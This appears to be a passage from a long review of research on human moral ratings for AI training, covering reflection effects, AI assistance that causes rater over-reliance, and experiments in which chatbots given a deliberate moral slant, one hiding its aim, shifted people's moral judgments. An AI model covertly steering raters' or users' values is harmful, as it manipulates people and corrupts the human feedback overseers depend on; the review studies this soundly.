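In the four studies of *The intuitive greater good*, Bago and De Neys (2019) asked each person the same question twice, because comparing groups can't show whether any individual overrode a first reaction. People first answered against a deadline while doing a memory task that made careful thought difficult. They then answered again without the deadline or the task.

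Bago and De Neys found that people who accepted the sacrifice after reflection had, in the vast majority of cases, accepted it from the start. If slow thought usually corrected an emotional reaction, most of them would have rejected it at first, but only a few did.

Anchoring may have exaggerated this stability, but it can't explain why so many accepted the sacrifice the first time. Greene's two processes might still exist if neither is reliably faster than the other. So raters who label quickly may already be taking consequences into account.

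A developer could use the same procedure to measure the effect of time, treating the hurried answer as the first verdict and the unhurried one as the assisted verdict. A comparison group would need to answer under time pressure both times.

The wording of an instruction to reflect may matter more than the time allowed for it. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on experiments in which some people thought about the reasons for their choices. They became more sensitive to moral norms, but not more sensitive to consequences. The dual-process model predicts the reverse, and the effect did not depend on how long people took. Perhaps rules come to mind more easily when people look for something they can state as a reason. Telling raters to think about their reasons is therefore not neutral, and whoever words the instruction can influence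 their judgments without adding any facts or arguments.

### Time to weigh an argument

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested whether time helps people tell a good argument from a bad one. Participants read about consensual sex between an adult brother and sister, followed by either a strong or a weak argument that it was morally acceptable. Some had extra time to reflect before they answered. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among those with extra time. This is consistent with reflection letting people respond to the quality of reasons.

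The result has not replicated well. The original study had 142 participants, according to Sykora's *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which shares its main title with the original paper, reports two preregistered replications with 347 and 717 Czech students. Some students had two minutes to reflect before answering, and the others had none. In the smaller replication, neither the time nor the strength of the argument made a difference. In the larger one, the strong argument had a very small advantage, which was no greater among students who had two minutes. The replicators concluded that the original effect either doesn't exist or depends on the setting or the participants.

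In another experiment, Paxton and colleagues tried to make people more reflective by giving them the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who did the puzzles first accepted more sacrifices. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed replications of the paper's findings. In at least one, people who did the puzzles first were no more willing to accept sacrifices.

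Reflection may still help people evaluate arguments on subjects other than incest, which many people condemn strongly whatever reasons they hear. But a developer shouldn't assume that a two-minute timer below a model's argument will make raters better at judging the argument.

### Reflective people are not the same as reflective conditions

People who reason more seem to judge some dilemmas differently. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, ran eight studies using puzzles, questionnaires about thinking style, learning tasks and brain scans. With ordinary dilemmas, the questionnaires and puzzles gave inconclusive results, even though one study had 1,127 participants. They also used process dissociation, which measures concern with outcomes (U) separately from concern with rules against harm (D). Stronger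 reasoning went with higher U but was unrelated to D.

These correlations between people don't show that a given rater would care more about outcomes after thinking for longer. In the study with 1,127 people, participants had judged the dilemmas at some point between 2005 and 2017, and the researchers contacted them again in 2017 to measure their thinking style. The comparison therefore assumes that thinking style is fairly stable. *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* suggests that such differences between people may be present from the start of a judgment rather than arising in a later, slower step.

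The kind of reasoning matters as well. Byrd and Conway, in *Not all who ponder count costs*, found that people who did well on arithmetic puzzles had stronger utilitarian tendencies, while those who did well on logical puzzles had stronger utilitarian and deontological tendencies. Hiring raters based on a reasoning test might therefore shift the labels, possibly in a way that depends on the test. This would change who does the rating without improving the conditions for existing raters.

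### Philosophers and the order of cases

Researchers can also check whether reflection protects moral verdicts from influences that everyone agrees are irrelevant, such as the order in which raters judge two cases. Suppose that 60% of raters accept pushing the stranger if they have just judged the switch dilemma, and 45% do if they judge the bridge dilemma first. If this 15-point difference remains when raters have ten minutes to think, the time has not removed the influence of order, even if it has changed the average verdict.

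Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether the order of cases affects the judgments of philosophers, who should be about as well prepared as anyone to resist such an effect. It did, despite their training and time to reflect. According to Rehren, the study had 2,686 participants, and the help consisted of a forced delay and an instruction to consider the scenario carefully. Response times confirmed that people given this help took longer, so the order effect can't be explained by their ignoring it.

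Philosophical training might even make the order of cases matter more, if philosophers feel especially bound to be consistent with their first verdict. Either way, developers can't count on expertise and a short pause to remove order effects. It is safer to show cases in random order and average over the orders.

### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

Hours of research and discussion might do more than a short delay, but they are expensive. A single slow judgment could take five hours, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, a research organization that worked with Evans and colleagues. In that time, a rater could make 600 judgments of 30 seconds each. At $20 an hour, the slow judgment would cost $100 and each quick one about 17 cents.

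Evans and colleagues asked whether a developer could collect many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then train a model to predict the missing slow ones. They built two tasks with known answers. In one, people had to estimate, without looking anything up, whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they judged whether a political statement was true and could search the web.

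On the estimation task, each person gave a probability after 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and could revise it again during another three minutes. For political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Even the slow judgments therefore took no more than about four minutes on the first task and eight on the second. The researchers collected 18,577 judgments from 619 people on the first task and 7,974 from 594 people on the second. Half of the participants answered no more than about five questions.

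The researchers then hid some slow judgments and scored each method by how closely it predicted them:

error = average of (predicted probability − actual slow probability)²

They ran the test with different numbers of slow judgments left in the training data. In the hardest version, the slow judgment remained in only about 3% of the cases where a person had answered a question. They also removed most of each person's quick answers to the hidden questions, so the methods often had to rely on other people's answers. Lower numbers in the table are better.

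| Prediction method | Estimation, all slow judgments | Estimation, about 3% | Politics, all slow judgments | Politics, about 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural network that learns about people and questions | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Trend in everyone's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| True answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
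| True answer, with people's usual confidence | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The method that followed the trend in everyone's answers reduced the error by 29% on estimation and 10% on politics, compared with always predicting 50%. With few slow judgments, the reductions fell to 17% and 7%, about 60% to 70% of the original benefit, which was already small.

Evans and colleagues were disappointed with their results and blamed their dataset. Slow judgments were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than they had hoped, so there was little change to predict. They also couldn't tell real differences between people from noise. The best two-thirds of participants might all have been equally skilled, which would have left the neural network little to learn about individuals. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the methods couldn't learn to recognize hard questions from their wording.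 The researchers recommended tasks that need more research, more answers from each person, and responses more detailed than a single probability.

The rows for the true answer show that predicting people's careful judgments is different from being right. A method that used the true answers and predicted that everyone would give them with full confidence did worse than always predicting 50%, because people were often unsure or mistaken. When adjusted for people's usual confidence, this method beat every other one on politics. On estimation, predicting from the trend in other people's answers was still more accurate when all the slow judgments were available.

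Ought has since discontinued the app that collected the data. It had seen the project as a simple test case for distillation, in which developers train a fast model to predict judgments that people make with increasing amounts of help. Language models have improved since 2018, and a current one could supply much of the knowledge that the earlier methods lacked. This would help it recognize hard questions and find true answers, but the slow judgments in the data would still hardly differ from the quick ones.

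### What a moral version would have to show

Neither task involved moral judgment. Evans and colleagues say their method doesn't require a true answer. They tried a more subjective task, in which researchers rated how useful papers were for their own work, but got too little data. Moral verdicts might suit the method in one respect, because people's values differ in ways that a model could learn. Factual judgments tend to move towards the truth as people learn more, but nobody knows whether hours of moral reflection would make raters agree more or less, so researchers can't build either pattern into a model.

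A developer who only needs an average could avoid predicting individual verdicts:

estimated slow approval = quick approval in all cases + average change in cases judged both ways

Suppose raters quickly approve of 52% of 10,000 answers from a model. For a random 200 of the answers, they also get an afternoon to reflect, and approval falls by four points. The estimated approval after reflection for all 10,000 is then 48%. If reflection changed a fifth of the 200 verdicts, in either direction, the standard error of this estimate is about 3.2 points. Using the 200 slow verdicts alone would give a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the quick ones add little. If reflection changed only 5% of the verdicts, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, so quick verdicts are more useful when reflection changes fewer of them.

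Predicting individual labels is harder, because even a rater's slow verdict may vary from day to day. If a rater gives the same slow answer 86% of the time, no method can predict it correctly more often than that on average. Any method should also beat copying the quick verdict. If reflection changes one verdict in ten, copying is right 90% of the time, but it is wrong in every case where reflection changed the verdict.

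## How the help is displayed: evidence, reasoning or a recommended verdict

Suppose a model looks into the kidney case and concludes that patient B should get the transplant. A developer could show raters only the sources the model found, or add the model's reasoning or recommendation. Raters may respond quite differently to each version, even though the underlying research is the same. To judge whether they respond well, researchers need to know when the model was wrong, so most experiments on this use questions with agreed answers.

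### One fact-check, displayed nine ways

For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict became the answer key.

A model then checked every sentence too. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, explained what they implied about each claim and gave an overall verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence and kept the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that gave this verdict as the model's confidence. The model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone.

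Raters could add the most where the model was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right only 60.5% of the time. Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 people on these sentences. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the model's output. One display contained two full checks that argued for opposite verdicts, like a very short debate. The researchers warned all assisted raters that the model could be wrong.

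| What raters saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposed checks | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but only 67.3% is consistent with the separate figures for when the model was right and when it was wrong.

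Jain and colleagues say raters over-rely on help when it makes them less accurate on questions the model got wrong, and under-rely on it when they still answer incorrectly on questions the model got right. Quotes and search results raised raters' accuracy by eight points when the model was right and did not lower it when the model was wrong. With the model's reasoning and verdict added, accuracy rose by about 15 points when the model was right but fell by about 16 when it was wrong.

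A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone made people less accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly. On trolley dilemmas, by contrast, Krügel and colleagues found that a bare recommendation swayed people as much as one with reasons. Fact-checkers can look for the answer elsewhere, which may make a bare verdict easier for them to disregard.

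The evidence of over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotes help. Over-reliance on the fuller displays had p-values below 0.001, while the gain from quotes had a p-value of 0.023 and was the only significant gain among nine displays. Even if none of the displays had worked, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would have been roughly one in three. Raters who saw the quotes were also not significantly more accurate overall than those who saw everything except the confidence score.

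A model's research can be useful even when its conclusion is wrong. The model can find the right page and misread it, and a rater who sees the quote without the model's interpretation may understand it correctly. Jain and colleagues classified the help as right or wrong only by the final verdict, so some of the "wrong" help probably contained good evidence.

The two opposed checks avoided over-reliance, but so would giving no help. Raters who saw the checks did no better than unassisted raters, even when the model was right. The two checks together were twice as long as the next longest display, and raters may have ignored them. Jain and colleagues had also not trained the model to argue both sides, so the result is weak evidence of what a better debate could do.

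### Practice, pay and feedback

When Jain and colleagues reran the study with raters from the same pool, who had become more practised, quotes and search results no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. Unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%. The complete display, including the confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%, but the reasoning and verdict without that score did not significantly lower it.

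This also makes one of the paper's main results harder to interpret. When raters judged the hard sentences and the model judged the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3% if the raters had quotes and 89.3% if they had no help. But the raters with quotes took part later, and many may have practised in the earlier rounds. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of the gain.

In one version, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Those working alone did better on the sentences the model got wrong, but those who saw its reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it.

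Feedback on whether advice was correct might help, but moral raters don't get any. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people without feedback did not rely more on good advisers than on bad ones, though their ratings distinguished between the advisers slightly better than their behavior did. Even with feedback, participants in one experiment rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed it on 61% of the final trials. So if raters say they distrust a model, a developer can't conclude that they are ignoring it.

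### Why an explanation can crowd out the evidence

Raters who have both a model's conclusion and its sources may not read the sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess with help from an AI fact-checker. Participants could click to open the two documents the model had used. Some also saw an explanation of its verdict or of its uncertainty, and others saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants most often named the documents as their most useful source of information, but used them less when they had an explanation. They went back to the documents when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient.

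That is sensible as long as people can recognize a flawed explanation. It fails when the explanation is wrong but convincing, because nothing prompts them to open the documents. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people opened any of the linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. So showing moral raters quotes below a recommendation may affect them much as the recommendation alone would.

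### Human corrections that disappear

An average can hide over-reliance, as the fullest display in the Google experiment did. Shi and colleagues therefore split accuracy into two parts. Let q₀ be the chance that raters are right when the model is wrong, and q₁ the chance that they are right when the model is right. Then:

overall accuracy = P(model right) × q₁ + P(model wrong) × q₀

Raters can correct a model's mistakes only to the extent that q₀ is above zero. If help raises q₁ but lowers q₀, overall accuracy may stay the same even though raters catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

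Shi and colleagues measured this on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, on subjects such as cultural knowledge, deception by AI systems and unsafe actions by robots. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters and took the most common answer among three raters per question.

One kind of help was a list of candidate answers and rationales from Claude Sonnet. For the other, Google's Gemini broke the question into subquestions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit those answers and answered the remaining subquestions themselves. Gemini then either broke the question down further or combined the answers into a final one for the rater to review. In practice, this left raters little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subquestions.

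| Help | Overall accuracy | When the model was wrong (q₀) | When the model was right (q₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Subquestions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

The last column can be calculated from the other columns and how often each model was right. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions, and unassisted raters corrected 36.7% of those errors, which is 12.7% of all questions (0.347 × 0.367), or about 500. When raters could see Sonnet's candidate answers, they corrected only about 280.

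Shi and colleagues collected the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. These comparisons are therefore observational, and some of the drop in q₀ could reflect differences in who took part. The groups also differed in size. On the robot questions, for instance, 11 people worked alone and 43 had subquestions. Still, the drop was similar for two kinds of help from two models, and the Google experiment found the same pattern when raters saw a verdict with reasons.

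The robot questions resemble a moral verdict more than most of the others, because raters had to decide whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse. On detailed plans that were unsafe, unassisted raters were right 89.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subquestions, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Raters with help were more likely to approve both safe and unsafe plans.

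An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. Raters saw a model's two most likely answers on 191 questions where the model was especially unsure. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong. But their unassisted accuracy on these questions was only 28.4%, so they had few correct answers to lose.

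Xu and colleagues also found that subquestions made no difference to how well raters detected deception. They suspect that the subquestions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was being deceptive. Subquestions could omit a moral question in the same way. A model might break the kidney case into how long each patient has waited and how many dependents each has, but leave out whether dependents should count.

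### Which reply is better?

Of the datasets Shi and colleagues used, Attune comes closest to a judgment of value. It is based on *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), in which 11 American adults held 200 conversations with language models on topics such as friends, money and politics. After each conversation, participants reviewed every turn and compared alternative replies. Shi and colleagues turned 800 of these comparisons into two-option questions and counted the reply the original participant had preferred as correct.

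In one question, a user worries that writing for streaming audiences has changed the art. Reply A addresses the user's specific point and ends with a question. Reply B opens by assuring the user that many people share this concern, then uses much the same text as A. The original participant and all three unassisted raters preferred A.

Three other raters worked through Gemini's subquestions. One subquestion was which reply offered "more empathetic and detailed validation of the user's concern", and Gemini had filled in B with 100% confidence. Another was which reply was better overall, and Gemini had again filled in B. All three raters chose B. They took between 57 and 347 seconds, against 27 to 80 for the raters without help. Gemini had chosen and answered every question, so the extra time may not mean they thought harder. Its question about validation assumed that validating the user makes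 a reply good. Someone who cared more about engaging with the user's argument would have asked a different question.

Three more raters saw Sonnet's candidate answers for this question, and all three also chose B. Shi and colleagues picked this example from the questions where help had changed the most answers, so it shows how help can steer people but not how often it does.

Another of their examples shows how easily the answer key can be disputed. A user asks whether studies have found that music has bad effects on hormones. Both replies make the same four points, but A ends by asking whether these resemble what the user saw in a movie. The original participant and the unassisted raters preferred A, but all the raters given either kind of help chose B. Sonnet wrote in its rationale that the movie question seemed out of place, and Gemini treated it as irrelevant in its subquestions.

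The user had probably mentioned the movie earlier in the conversation, but neither the models nor the raters could see that part. The objection was reasonable given the text they could see. The assisted raters over-relied on the models by the definition above, but they may have judged the visible text well.

The overall results for Attune raise the same doubt. If nobody can tell what the original participant liked, a change from "right" to "wrong" means little. On the 412 questions in the test set, raters matched the original participant's preference 46.1% of the time without help, 50.2% with candidate answers and 44.7% with subquestions. Guessing would give about 50%, and Sonnet scored 53.4%.

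One finding from Attune doesn't depend much on the quality of the answer key. Shi and colleagues listed Sonnet's candidate answers in random order and hid which one it favored. When the favored answer was wrong and the list included the right one, only 16% of the answers that raters picked from the list were right. Unassisted raters were right about 38% of the time when Sonnet was wrong, judging by the study's other figures. The rationales probably revealed which answer Sonnet favored, or were simply better for that answer. Hiding a model's recommendation is therefore not enough if its rationales still favor one answer.

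### What remains measurable without an answer key

Without an answer key, q₀ and q₁ are undefined for moral verdicts. Jain and colleagues name moral reasoning as an area that may lack good reference labels. They also argue that humans are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. That argument is plausible for Attune, where the question is what one person liked, but it doesn't help with the kidney case, because a human gives both the first verdict and the assisted verdict, and the developer has to choose between them.

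Researchers can still measure how far raters move towards the model. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the advice. The weight of advice does the same for ratings on a scale:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (advised rating − first rating)

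If a rater first gives an act 2 out of 7, the model recommends 6 and the rater ends at 5, the rater has moved three of the four points toward the recommendation, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the rater ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully.

Neither measure shows whether the rater was right to change their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, makes this point about agreement and switching in general. The measures also miss raters who agreed with the model from the start. These raters may be careless too. According to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. A rater who picked patient B for a poor reason may read a poor argument for B and become more certain.

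In an experiment on another task without agreed answers, AI suggestions greatly changed people's choices. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations, most of them about vaccines and COVID-19 in New York. Five people labeled each excerpt, deciding which of 20 themes it contained. Without help, the majority chose only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 would have suggested. When annotators saw the suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on the display.

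The strongest display, which highlighted the suggested themes in advance, raised from 8% to 38% the share of suggestions that all five annotators accepted. A developer who saw only the labels might have taken this agreement as a sign of quality.

Showing annotators a model's suggestions also made that model look better, though it had not improved. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the majority labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong labels and missing ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The score for Meta's Llama rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators had seen Llama's suggestions. A developer who tests a model on moral verdicts that the model helped to produce will probably get an inflated score too.

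### Substitutes for an answer key

Peer review has a similar problem. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) argues that efforts to improve reviewers have no stable target because reviewers can't reliably judge criteria such as a paper's significance at the time of the decision. But they can check fairly reliably whether a paper reports everything it should. Researchers can also check some parts of moral rating and build tests around those.

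Researchers could check annotators with cases on which nearly everyone agrees. Schroeder and colleagues tested basic understanding by mixing in items whose labels at least 13 of 15 people had agreed on beforehand. Annotators failed 11.6% of these checks, with no significant difference between those who had help and those who didn't, even though the help had greatly changed their other labels. Annotators who copy a model will pass such a check whenever the model is right.

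To detect over-reliance, researchers must have the model recommend the answer that nearly everyone rejects. Venerina and colleagues did this in 12 of their 18 dilemmas. In the kidney case, a model could argue that the richer of two otherwise similar patients should go first. If 3% of unassisted raters and 11% of assisted ones pick the richer patient, the eight-point difference measures over-reliance. This measure would probably understate over-reliance in contested cases, because people's verdicts are most stable where everyone agrees. The test also depends on the consensus being right, because a rater who rejects a popular prejudice after reading a good argument would count as over-reliant.

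Researchers can also plant factual errors. Suppose the model's summary gives average survival on dialysis as one to two years, while the source beside it gives five to ten. Researchers could count how many raters notice the error and how many change their verdict because of it, then repeat the test with different displays. If 60% of raters notice the error when they see only the summary and source, and 35% do when they also see a recommendation, the recommendation has made them less careful. The source has to be on the screen, since otherwise raters who miss the error may have had no way to check it. Afterwards, the researchers should tell raters about the error and discard the labels.

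This test has correct answers only for questions of fact. A rater might catch every false number and still unthinkingly accept the claim that waiting time matters more than dependents.

The rater's own later verdict is a third substitute. Researchers could ask the rater again after a few weeks, without help, and count the earlier help as good if it had moved the rater towards that later answer. This method uses the rater's own standards, but the later answer also varies by chance, so researchers would need a comparison group to see how much agreement to expect without help.

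If raters returned to their first verdict, the reason would also be unclear. Like Bohm's former students, they might have escaped the supplier's influence or just forgotten what they learned. And if a model's slant has a lasting effect, the later verdict will reflect it too.

Researchers can use two suppliers with opposed views to compare displays without deciding which verdict is right. For each display, they would measure the source gap, the part of the shift that depends on the supplier. If the gap is 12 points when raters see recommendations and 4 when they see only quotes, suppliers have less control over the verdict with quotes. A small gap can also mean that raters ignored the help, as they may have done with Google's opposed checks. A short quiz on the facts would help show whether they did.

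### Choosing the evidence

Of the displays that Google tested, quotes with search results are the most promising for moral rating. But the supplier still decides what to quote, and accurate quotes can be as one-sided as the two death-penalty lectures were.

In fact-checking, the claim being checked limits this freedom. If the claim is that strawberries contain vitamin C, a quote about their price is plainly irrelevant. In a moral case, people disagree about which facts are relevant, so choosing the quotes partly settles the question. The Google model also gathered its quotes before it gave a verdict, whereas a model that had already chosen patient B could look for quotes that support that choice. Developers could reduce this risk by having one model collect the evidence before another judges the case, although both might overlook the same considerations.

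Warren and colleagues describe evaluative AI, in which a system gives evidence for and against each option and recommends none. This would stop a supplier from leaving out one patient's case entirely. The supplier could still choose a weak argument for A and a strong one for B, as Sonnet may have done with its candidate answers. A developer could limit this by having a model that favors A argue for A and a model that favors B argue for B, with the same word limit for each. Short texts would also make raters less likely to give up, as they may have done with Google's opposed checks.

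Raters also need to know where the evidence comes from. Warren and colleagues deliberately left out the names of their sources, but participants still tried to guess how reliable the sources were. A rater who has to guess whether a survival figure comes from a hospital registry or a campaign group may well guess wrong.

Finally, a developer could show raters what the supplier left out. The Google display partly did this by letting raters open the full search results and see what the model had not quoted. But this takes time, and few raters may be willing to repeat the supplier's work. Raters who got only the search results, with no selected quotes, spent longer on each sentence than any other group and were not significantly more accurate than raters without help (68.7% against 67.3%). Raters need someone to select the evidence, and in moral cases that selection can favor one side.

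## When the supplier has a moral slant: experiments, feedback into training, and safeguards

If raters carry a supplier's moral slant into later cases, the developer will keep collecting slanted labels after the help has stopped. In two experiments from 2026, researchers deliberately gave chatbots a slant, then tested how far the chatbots moved people's moral judgments and whether the change lasted.

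### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Lyu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, each participant was randomly assigned one of the chatbots, discussed each dilemma with it in two or three exchanges, and then judged that dilemma again. Two weeks after that, participants judged the dilemmas a third time without a chatbot.

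The researchers used process dissociation to score concern with rules against harm (D) and concern with outcomes (U). The scores below are in standard deviations, and zero is roughly the average for the whole experiment.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-minded | D | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-minded | U | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-minded | D | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
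| Outcome-minded | U | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles, and its other score did not change significantly. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on D and 0.98 on U. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, or 59% and 74% of their earlier size.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalized the arguments, but some may simply have remembered their earlier decisions, because the final test used the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed. The difference matters to a developer because a new principle affects every label the rater gives from then on, rather than just the label for one remembered dilemma.

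The second experiment comes closer to answering this. In it, 274 Americans were assigned to the rule-minded chatbot, the outcome-minded chatbot or no chatbot, and judged the dilemmas once. Because assignment was random, the difference between each chatbot group and the no-chatbot group can be used to estimate a net shift.

| Score | Net shift, rule-minded chatbot | Net shift, outcome-minded chatbot | Common shift | Size of source gap |
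|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | +0.63 | −0.10 | +0.27 | 0.37 |
| U | −0.60 | +0.61 | about 0 | 0.61 |

For U, the shift depended entirely on which chatbot people used. The outcome-minded chatbot made them more concerned with consequences, and the other chatbot moved them just as far the other way. A developer who used only the outcome-minded chatbot might have credited the change in raters' views to better thinking.

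Participants then rated 11 proposed laws on subjects such as abortion, gun ownership, torture of terrorists and compulsory vaccination. The chatbots had not tried to persuade anyone about these laws. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-minded chatbot raised D, and that this lowered people's willingness to vote for all 11 laws and their agreement with 10. They found no such effects of the outcome-minded chatbot through U.

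These are indirect effects, which researchers calculate by multiplying the chatbot's effect on D by the relationship between D and support for the law. For the abortion law, the chatbot raised D by 0.63 and the indirect effect was −0.52 points on a seven-point scale, so a person one standard deviation higher on D must have rated the law about 0.8 points lower. But only the chatbot was assigned at random. People with a high D might oppose abortion for religious reasons, and the product would then be negative even if the chatbot had changed nobody's mind about abortion. The main article reports these products but not the groups' average ratings of each law, so it is weak evidence that views on policy changed.

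If they did move, it was not to the left or right, since the list included both gun restrictions and torture. But all 11 laws were new, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that rule-minded people prefer to leave things as they are. Participants may instead have picked up a habit of saying no. Someone who rejects every harm in the dilemmas gets a D of 1 and a U of 0, so this habit would raise D, lower U and reduce support for any new law. The rule-minded chatbot had all three effects, if the indirect ones are real. Adding proposals to repeal existing laws would help to distinguish a principle from a habit of saying no.

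### A chatbot that argued against the first rating

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a chatbot that hid its aim. In a laboratory in Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a scale from 1 to 9. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. For the other four, a control chatbot discussed a harmless topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

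The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. At exactly 5, the direction was random. The high ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. The low ratings, which only 26 of the returning participants had given, rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Average ratings in the control conversations hardly changed.

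Regression to the mean would also make high ratings fall and low ones rise. The overall control average can't rule this out, because it mixes high and low ratings, whose movements cancel. The study's main measure, a "persuasion index", has the same weakness. For the persuasive chatbot, any movement in the intended direction was scored as positive, so regression would count as persuasion. For the control chatbot, rises were scored as positive and falls as negative, so regression would mostly cancel out.

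Teng and colleagues address this in a supplementary analysis that splits the control ratings into those above and below 5. Neither set changed significantly over the five minutes of conversation. Both high and low ratings moved significantly more with the persuasive chatbot than in the control condition, though the result for high ratings was borderline (p = 0.045). The immediate effect therefore mostly holds.

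The evidence that the effect lasts is much weaker. The supplementary analysis of the follow-up compares the second rating with the third, but the comparison that matters is between the first and the third. Between the second and third ratings, high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But it also means that the control ratings were moving towards the lowered ones, and that some of the drop would have happened within two weeks anyway.

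A rough calculation suggests how much of the change regression to the mean could explain. Participants' first ratings averaged about 6.1. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 between ratings about a week apart. If the same correlation holds over two weeks, regression alone would lower the high ratings by about 0.5 points and raise the low ones by about 1.0. The actual changes were 0.7 and 1.5, which would leave lasting effects of perhaps 0.2 and 0.5 points. These figures are only a guess, because the correlation comes from different dilemmas and a different scale, but they are well below the large effects that the study reports. Regression could also explain why the effect seemed to grow after the conversation.

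The researchers could have avoided the problem by choosing the direction at random. If the chatbot had argued for leniency in half of the cases that a participant rated 7 and for strictness in the other half, regression would have affected both halves equally. The experiment also can't distinguish a slanted supplier from a helpful one, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale and an impartial discussion of both sides might do the same. Choosing the direction at random would have addressed this too.

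Participants' views of how much punishment people deserved changed less. The persuasive chatbot had a small immediate effect on these ratings overall, but the effect was gone after two weeks. Teng and colleagues point out that they told the chatbot to change immorality ratings and did not mention punishment. Even so, someone who really came to see an act as less wrong might also want a lighter punishment for it.

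### Did people notice?

Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants rated the persuasive and control chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, but this doesn't follow from the ratings. Participants can notice that a chatbot wants them to be more lenient and still find it convincing. They can also find a chatbot convincing on an unrelated subject, such as cats. And with only 53 people, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the ratings were equal.

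A more direct test would be to ask people, after each conversation, whether the chatbot seemed to favor a harsher judgment, a milder one or neither. If they guessed the direction no better than chance, they probably hadn't noticed it. Krügel and colleagues found that most people thought they would have given the same verdict without advice. That is better evidence of unawareness, although those people could see what the advice was.

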